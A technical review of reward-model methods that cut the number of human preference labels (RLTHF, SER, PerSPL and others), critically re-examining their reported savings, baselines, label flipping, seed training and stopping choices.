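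Experiments that choose which pairs to label have a stronger reason to treat an AI judge's labels as human truth. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer every prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt and about 26 million across 60,000 prompts. Each selection rule picks different pairs. No human dataset contains all those labels, but an AI judge can supply any of them on request. The researchers say they use a judge to make large comparisons controlled and repeatable, not to replace human preferences altogether. The Gemini-based simulator in the exploration experiments serves the same purpose.

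A stand-in for human labels can be useful for ranking methods even if it is a poor guide to how many labels they save. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated annotators that cost $6 per 1,000 judgments, about a fiftieth of the human price. They ran eleven methods with simulated feedback and again with human feedback, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate human labels. Their basic GPT-4 judge agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But it was too consistent, and methods trained on its labels did not over-optimize the reward model the way methods trained on human labels did. To reproduce that behavior, the researchers mixed 13 differently prompted annotators and flipped 25% of the labels at random. RLTHF, which reports one of the largest savings in human labels,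 also changed 25% of the labels in one dataset, but to make them more consistent.

### How RLTHF works

In RLTHF, people relabel the pairs that GPT-4o most likely got wrong. Xu and colleagues find those pairs and train on the new labels in five steps:

1. A reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trains on GPT-4o's labels for every pair. It then scores the same pairs, and each pair gets a margin, which is the score of the answer GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the other.
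2. The researchers sort the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest. The resulting curve drops steeply, flattens out and drops steeply again. They call the first bend the elbow and the second the knee. GPT-4o's labels are mostly right before the elbow and least reliable after the knee.
3. At the far end, some margins are strongly negative. If the margin at the elbow is 3, any pair below −3 counts as a clear mistake by GPT-4o, and the method reverses its label without asking anyone. Human labeling starts at that point.
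4. The next training set contains each human label four times, plus the AI labels from the more reliable part of the curve. In early rounds this part stops well short of the knee, and later it extends closer to it.
5. A new reward model trains on this set, and the process repeats from the scoring in step 1.

The best results came from running the loop on a random quarter of the dataset. For HH-RLHF, that is about 40,000 of 161,000 pairs. Each round used human labels for 4% of the quarter, or about 1,600 pairs, so six rounds used about 9,700 labels, or 6% of the full dataset. These labels raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The final reward model then labeled the whole dataset, and a new reward model trained on those labels reached 91.8%.

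The researchers picked the quarter-size subset and the 6% stopping point after comparing accuracy on test pairs. A developer would need extra human labels to make the same choice, and the 6% doesn't include them.

### Self-training without human labels

Xu and colleagues also ran the loop without human labels, which makes it self-training on AI labels. Both versions in the table started from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini, and each round of the full method added human labels for another 1% of the dataset.

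| Round | HH-RLHF, no human labels | HH-RLHF, full method | Summaries, no human labels | Summaries, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 79.9% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 82.7% | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| 3 | 73.5% | 84.7% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 87.6% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 87.7% | 75.2% | 83.7% |

In RLTHF, five rounds of self-training added 0.7 points on HH-RLHF and 0.5 on summaries, about as much as scores normally varied between rounds. SSRM gained 15 points from self-training. The starting labels probably explain the difference. SSRM's first model had learned from a small number of correct labels, and its mistakes came largely from having seen too few examples. Most of the mistakes in RLTHF's first model came from the biases of the AI judge, which had labeled every pair in its subset. Retraining on labels the model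 already agrees with can't reveal those biases.

### The "return on investment" ratios

The random baseline combined GPT-4o's labels with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs. Xu and colleagues define return on investment as the gain in accuracy per human label. They report that RLTHF's return was 15.9 times the random baseline's on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times on summaries.

Since both methods used the same number of human labels, that number cancels:

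ratio = RLTHF's gain in accuracy / random baseline's gain in accuracy

RLTHF gained 14.9 points on HH-RLHF, so the random baseline must have gained about 0.94 points. On summaries, RLTHF gained 9.2 points and the random baseline gained about 1.7.

The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the random baseline's gain, is so small. If the test set had 4,000 pairs, the number used for the win rates, and two models differed on a tenth of them, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. Moving the random baseline's gain by that much in either direction gives a ratio anywhere from 10 to 34 for HH-RLHF and from 4 to 7 for summaries. The gains themselves, 14.9 points against the random baseline's 0.9 on HH-RLHF, are more informative and much more stable.

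The random baseline was also bound to do badly. If GPT-4o mislabels about a quarter of the pairs, checking a random 6% corrects only about 1.5% of the labels. The baseline also lacked RLTHF's repetition and filtering, and Xu and colleagues describe it as a strawman. A ratio of 15.9 doesn't mean that random labeling needs 15.9 times as many human labels to catch up, which would be true only if its accuracy rose linearly with the number of human labels.

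Random selection is much harder to beat when every method trains in the same way. Melikidze and colleagues compared rules for choosing which two answers to label, using the same prompts, judge and starting model for each. Random pairs raised the RewardBench 2 score by 27.8 points. The best rule raised it by 33.9, about 1.2 times the gain from random pairs. Double Thompson sampling, which did well in the 2024 exploration experiments, raised it by only 22.4.

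### The flipped labels

According to an appendix to RLTHF, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels on the pairs where the model scored the rejected answer higher. These pairs made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries. The researchers used the resulting labels as the true "human" labels in all their experiments.

The 6% figure in the HH-RLHF experiment refers to 9,700 labels that a model trained on all 161,000 had already corrected. A developer who collected only 9,700 human comparisons would not have that model, so their labels would lack those corrections.

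The flipping also made the preferences easier to learn. Every training label now agreed with a single reward model, so another reward model could in principle learn nearly all of them, without human disagreement limiting its accuracy. This explains how RLTHF could reach about 90% on HH-RLHF, far above what other models score on the original labels. Test accuracy that high implies that the researchers flipped the test labels too.

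One can estimate what the results would look like against the original labels. If a share f of the test labels is flipped, and the flips are unrelated to the model's mistakes, then

accuracy on original labels = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)f

where A is the accuracy on flipped labels. With f = 0.25, the rise from 74.7% to 89.6% becomes a rise from 62% to 70%, so the gain is half as large. On summaries, with f = 0.20, the gain shrinks from 9.2 points to 5.5.

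The label count changes too. If the flipped labels are correct and the originals contain 25% random errors, the earlier formula for noisy labels implies that an original label carries about a quarter of the information of a corrected one. Matching the information in 6% of the corrected labels would then take about 24% of the original ones, which reduces the headline factor from 17 to about 4. This estimate is rough because real errors cluster on close calls, the pairs RLTHF sends to people.

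### The case for flipping

Xu and colleagues argue that using the original labels would have put their method, RLTHF, at an unfair disadvantage. Annotators' mistakes end up in the same part of the curve as the pairs that are hard for GPT-4o, so RLTHF would collect an unusually large share of wrong labels and pass them on to later rounds. They also expect annotators to make fewer mistakes when they do only 6% of the work.

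Careful labels on a few thousand pairs may well be much better than the originals. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries, two researchers agreed about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on how hard the comparisons were, but about 95% after discussing them. Careful labels would cost more per pair, though, so the saving in money would be smaller than the saving in labels.

The flipping procedure follows *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and, for each pair, averaged the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. They also compared the original labels in the validation set with GPT-4's. Among the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, GPT-4 agreed with the original label only 16% of the time, so most of those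 labels were probably wrong. Among pairs with an average near zero, it agreed 54% of the time, so flipping those labels is close to guessing. Xu and colleagues flipped every pair with a negative score, however small, and used one reward model instead of ten.

Their strongest evidence comes from testing the resulting language models. They used DPO to train one model on the original labels and another on the flipped ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each against the starting model on 4,000 prompts. The table also includes the models from their main comparison, whose "human" baseline used the flipped labels.

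| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate | Summaries win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped labels ("human" baseline) | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Flipping clearly helped on HH-RLHF, where it added 4.7 points, but the 0.8 points it added on summaries could be due to chance. More consistent training labels alone may produce such a gain, even if some flips were wrong.

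The flipping made this comparison harder for RLTHF because it raised the score of the "human" baseline. RLTHF still beat that baseline, and it beat the original human labels by 7.1 points on HH-RLHF and 2.9 on summaries. But the original labels were easy to match. GPT-4o's labels alone came within 0.2 points of them on summaries, and adding randomly chosen human labels from the flipped set was enough to score slightly higher than the original labels on both datasets. The win rates are therefore good evidence that RLTHF produces useful training data, at least as judged by an AI, but weak evidence that it needs 6% of the human labels, since by this measure a developer could match the original dataset with fewer.

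## Reward-model size and the stopping point

The pretrained network that researchers choose for the reward model and the point at which they stop can change a reported saving in human labels severalfold, even when the baseline is well tuned and the labels are reliable.

### Larger networks need fewer labels

Pretraining gives a larger network more useful features, so it needs fewer labeled comparisons to reach a given accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the network size raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while doubling the number of labels raised it by 1.1. At those rates, doubling the network size helped as much as using 2^(1.8/1.1), or about three, times as many labels. In Anthropic's fit for helpfulness data, it helped only as much as using 1.4 times as many.

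The choice of network can affect accuracy more than any label-saving method. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports accuracies on Reddit summaries of 65.3% for Pythia-2.8B and 73.7% for Llama-7B-chat. At 1.1 points per doubling of the labels, closing this 8.4-point gap would take more than seven doublings, though the two networks differ in pretraining as well as size.

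Label-saving methods usually have less room to improve the accuracy of a large network. He et al. gave their larger network a smaller share of the labels for this reason. Shen et al. compared training on random pairs with training on pairs whose two answers were clearly different. The clearly different pairs often gave better accuracy in a 350-million-parameter network, but made little difference in networks with a billion or more parameters.

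A smaller gain in accuracy does not necessarily mean a smaller saving factor. Suppose doubling the labels raises a small network's accuracy by 3 points and a large network's by 1 point. A method that produces the same gains has a saving factor of 2 for both networks, although the saving is harder to distinguish from noise on the large one.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that larger reward models and more data both generally improved accuracy, which showed no sign yet of levelling off. Aouad and colleagues' square-root formula fit all three of their network sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so within that range size seems to change the height of the curve more than its shape.

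### Larger networks write better pseudo-labels

A more accurate reward model also labels its own training data better. If its errors were random, then by the formula for noisy labels, a pseudo-label that is right 60% of the time would be worth about 0.04 clean labels. At 70% it would be worth 0.16, and at 80%, 0.36. Raising initial accuracy by ten points can therefore make each pseudo-label two to four times as valuable. Real pseudo-labels also contain repeated errors, so these values are probably too high.

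A larger network has less to gain from self-training but can do it better. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the network has already learned from the small set of human labels.

### Self-Evolved Reward Learning

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, tested self-training on networks of several sizes. Their method, SER, works as follows:

1. Train a seed reward model on 15% of the labeled comparisons.
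2. Score both answers in every unlabeled pair, and convert each score to a number between 0 and 1. SER treats this number as the probability that the answer is good.
3. Keep the pairs with one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If too few pairs qualify, keep those whose two numbers differ by more than 0.3 instead.
4. Retrain on the kept pairs and the data from earlier rounds, then return to step 2. Stop when too few pairs pass either filter.

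On HH-RLHF, "too few" means fewer than about 600 pairs, or 1% of the unlabeled pool. The published runs used the first filter in rounds one and two and the second filter in round three.

The first filter is loose because it admits answers scored 0.55 and 0.45, which correspond to a win probability of only 0.60 under the Bradley-Terry model, compared with the threshold of 0.8 in SSRM. Huang and colleagues intended the second filter to teach finer distinctions between answers of similar quality. It admits a pair at 0.95 and 0.60, both of which count as good. But a pair at 0.70 and 0.65 fails both filters, so the pairs with the closest scores are never used in training.

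SER also replaces the usual logistic loss with a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, Δ − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Once a pair's score difference reaches the target Δ, its loss is zero and it no longer changes the model. This may help explain why the second round, which mostly adds more easy pairs, improved accuracy least.

### SER's results

The table shows differences in accuracy from the full-label reference, in percentage points. StackOverflow is a dataset of programming answers ranked by users' votes. The seed column comes from subtracting SER's published gains of 1.3, 1.8 and 4.1 points.

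| Network | StackOverflow, seed | StackOverflow, SER | Average across datasets, SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −1.6 | −0.3 | +0.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.0 | +1.8 | +0.06 |
| Llama2-13B | −3.6 | +0.5 | −1.07 |

With Llama3-8B, the seed model and the reference model trained on all the labels both scored 69.0% on StackOverflow, so the 85% saving in labels there did not come from self-training. The dataset has more than three million pairs, so the seed model had at least 290,000 comparisons, and the learning curve was already flat. SER's extra 1.8 points may be a real improvement, but they can't be converted into a number of labels because no point on the supervised curve reaches that score.

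Huang and colleagues conclude from their StackOverflow results that larger models benefit more from self-training. They note that the largest model fell furthest behind its full-label reference on average, and suggest that larger models make better use of human labels. Both effects are plausible, but no two of the three models differ only in size. Llama2-13B, for example, is from an older generation than Llama3-8B. Averages of +0.12 and +0.06 are also far too small to distinguish from zero, since even on a test of 10,000 pairs, one accuracy score near 70% has a standard error of almost half a point.

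The paper also tests the reward models trained on UltraFeedback on RewardBench, but its published averages don't match its category scores. For Mistral-7B, the averages put SER 5.2 points above the full-label reference, although its largest lead in any category is 4.7 points. Equal weighting of the four categories gives these averages:

| Network | Seed | SER | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.2 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
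| Mistral-7B | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Llama2-13B | 63.2 | 70.7 | 70.5 |

By this calculation, SER roughly matches the full-label reference for all three models, but in the published averages it is 3.6 points behind for both Llama models.

Tests of the final language models are less informative. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B trained with the SER reward model tied with the version trained with the full-label reward model on 88.4% of prompts, but it also tied with the model from before reinforcement learning on 87.0%. Because the benchmark barely detected the effect of reinforcement learning, the high tie rate can't show that the two reward models are equally good.

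### Human labels used before the seed

SER's figure of 15% leaves out an earlier use of human labels. Before training any reward model, Huang and colleagues trained each network to imitate the preferred answers in 30% of the dataset. They set aside 65% for reward modeling and trained the seed model on 15% of that portion.

HH-RLHF's helpfulness data has about 118,000 comparisons. The imitation stage therefore used about 35,400 human choices, the seed 11,500 and the full-label reference 76,700. With the imitation stage included, SER used about 46,900 human choices and the reference 112,100, so the headline saving falls from a factor of 6.7 to 2.4. Imitating answers chosen at random might have worked nearly as well, but the paper doesn't test this.

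### Was the seed undertrained?

The seed model scored 56.9% on HH-RLHF, which is low for 11,500 comparisons. Anthropic's fit predicts about 67% for an 8-billion-parameter network with that many labels, about ten points higher. For 76,700 labels, the fit predicts 70.2%, close to the 70.45% that Huang and colleagues report for full-label training in their cost comparison.

Wu's experiments with swapped labels support the same conclusion. With 30% of its labels swapped, HH-RLHF carries about as much information as 26,000 clean labels, and a network with only 86 million parameters still reached about 63% accuracy. Halving the labels again would probably have lowered its accuracy by one or two points, leaving it well above SER's seed.

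If the accuracies of 56.9% and 70.45% come from the same network, accuracy rose by 4.9 points per doubling of the data between the seed and the full dataset. The highest gain per doubling that Shen and colleagues found was 4.7%.

The seed therefore looks undertrained, and the training settings may explain why. Huang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the network's original weights fixed. They trained the seed and the full-label reference with the same learning rate and two passes through the data, so the seed received only 15% as many updates. Some of SER's gain may come simply from further training. Giving the seed more passes or a higher learning rate would test this.

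A better seed could greatly reduce the saving. SER's final accuracy in the cost comparison was 68.56%. Logarithmic interpolation from a seed at 56.9% gives 59,000 equivalent labels and a saving factor of 5.1. From a seed at 67.3%, it gives about 25,000 labels and a factor of 2.1, and the share of the gap recovered falls from 86% to 40%. SER would probably also reach a higher final accuracy from a better seed, so 2.1 may be too low.

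### Three stopping points

Researchers choose how many steps to train the reward model in each round. Longer training often widens the score differences between responses even when the ranking doesn't improve, so more pairs pass the confidence filter. SER stops only when few predictions are confident, so longer training can keep it running for more rounds. This stopping rule needs no human labels, but it depends on the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

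Researchers also decide how many rounds of pseudo-labeling to run. SER's first round raised accuracy by an average of 4.54 points, out of an average total gain of 7.88. The table gives saving factors for these averages and for He and colleagues' Llama3-8B scores, calculated by logarithmic interpolation between the seed and the full-label reference.

| Rounds completed | SER, average | SSRM, Llama3-8B |
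|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3–2.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 | at most 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | about 6 | 5.2 |

SER's first-round factor is a range because it is unclear whether the total gain includes StackOverflow. All the SER factors are probably too high, because they rely on a weak seed with no measured point between it and the full-label reference. Even so, both methods' savings roughly double between the first and third rounds with no more human labels.

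The last decision is how many human labels to collect. Huang and colleagues varied this on HH-RLHF:

| Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15%, labeled by GPT-4o, then SER | 67.64% |
| 15%, labeled by people, then SER | 68.56% |
| 60%, labeled by people, then SER | 71.83% |
| 100%, labeled by people, ordinary training | 70.45% |

With 15% of the labels, SER scored 1.9 points below the full-label reference, and the headline factor was 6.7. With 60%, it scored 1.4 points above the reference, but the headline factor fell to 1.7. On this dataset, SER beat full-label training only when it used most of the labels. Replacing the human seed labels with GPT-4o's lowered the score by less than a point, so most of the result didn't depend on human labeling of the seed.

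The number of labels also affects how far reinforcement learning should go. According to Aouad and colleagues, the allowed KL divergence from the starting model should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Using 6.7 times as many comparisons would raise that allowance by ln 6.7, or about 1.9. If researchers train to the same divergence with both reward models, they may go too far with the one trained on fewer comparisons or stop too early with the other.

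### How errors reinforce themselves

Self-training can correct scattered mistakes but tends to reinforce consistent ones. Suppose an unlabeled pool contains ten equally common kinds of pairs. The first reward model is right on 70% of pairs in eight kinds and 40% in the other two, for an overall accuracy of 64%. In an extreme case, the retrained model treats all pairs of one kind alike, following the majority of their pseudo-labels. It would then be right on every pair in the first eight kinds and wrong on every pair in the other two, so its accuracy would rise to 80%.

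Further rounds could not fix the remaining 20%, because all the pseudo-labels on those pairs would now be wrong. The filter would not remove them, since the model would be confident about them. That confidence would look like evidence of accuracy, but it would only reflect the model's earlier labels.

A weak first model can get worse from the start. If it is right 60% of the time on five kinds of pairs and 45% of the time on the other five, its overall accuracy is 52.5%. The same process would lower that to 50%.

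Huang and colleagues give a proof that SER's accuracy never falls between rounds. The proof assumes that the first model beats guessing and that its confident predictions are right more than half the time. It also assumes, without showing it, that training on those predictions helps. The example with 52.5% accuracy shows why being right more than half the time doesn't guarantee this. In their own experiments, Llama2-13B's accuracy on UltraFeedback fell in the second round.

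To limit this problem, *GRAM-R²* labels a new batch of data in each round, so the model doesn't keep relabeling the same pairs, though earlier errors can persist in its weights. *ConsistRM* also tries to limit it by averaging past pseudo-labels, which dampens random changes between rounds but can preserve a mistake the model made several times early on.

### PerSPL: starting again each round

PerSPL, the October 2026 method for personalized reward models, randomly reinitializes everything except its frozen feature network before every round. This removes errors stored in the trained weights, but errors in the pseudo-labels can still pass to the next round.

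Xu and colleagues show how damaging those errors can be. PerSPL labels single answers as good or bad by comparing their scores with a threshold for each user. But a reward model trained on pairs learns only the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. If one prompt's answers score 101 and 100 and another's score 1 and 0, a threshold of 50 would mark both of the first prompt's answers as good and both of the second's as bad. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty, called centering, that pulls the average score of each labeled pair toward zero.

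The table shows accuracy on Reddit summaries for users whose labels helped train the shared model.

| Training data | 100 labels per user | 150 labels per user |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| Labels and pseudo-labels, no centering | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| Labels and pseudo-labels, with centering | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Pseudo-labels raised accuracy at both label counts with centering but lowered it by about six points without it, even though every round started fresh. New users, who each supplied 50 labels, saw smaller gains of 0.4 and 0.7 points.

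On HelpSteer2, where simulated users weigh human ratings differently, PerSPL beat MRM, the strongest competing method, by 0.8 to 1.1 points at 50, 100 and 200 labels per user. For new users, PerSPL's accuracy rose from 65.5% with 10 labels to 66.0% with 50. MRM scored 64.7% at both counts, so its curve can't be used to convert PerSPL's gain into a number of labels saved.

The benefit also depended on which language models wrote the unlabeled answers. In a test with 20% of the labels flipped, PerSPL added 3.2 points when the same models had written the labeled and unlabeled answers, but only 0.7 points when different models had written the unlabeled ones.

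### Choosing the best round

Researchers who run several rounds and report the one with the highest test score will overstate the saving, even if no round is better than another. Suppose three rounds produce equally accurate models, and any two differ on 100 of 1,000 test pairs. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the best of the three scores is on average about 0.6 points too high. If the learning curve rises by one point per doubling of the human labels, that error inflates the saving factor by about 50%.

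Choosing the round on separate validation pairs avoids this bias but adds to the label count. SER's stopping rule avoids the extra labels in principle, but Huang and colleagues picked its thresholds by comparing the reward model's performance at three candidate values for each. They also call the same accuracy curves validation results in the text and test results in the plots, so it is unclear whether the final test was independent of those choices.

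Xu and colleagues ran PerSPL for a fixed number of rounds and training steps and reported the last saved model for every random seed, so they couldn't pick a lucky checkpoint for each seed. They may still have chosen the learning rate, confidence threshold and weight on the human labels based on results, since these settings differed between datasets.
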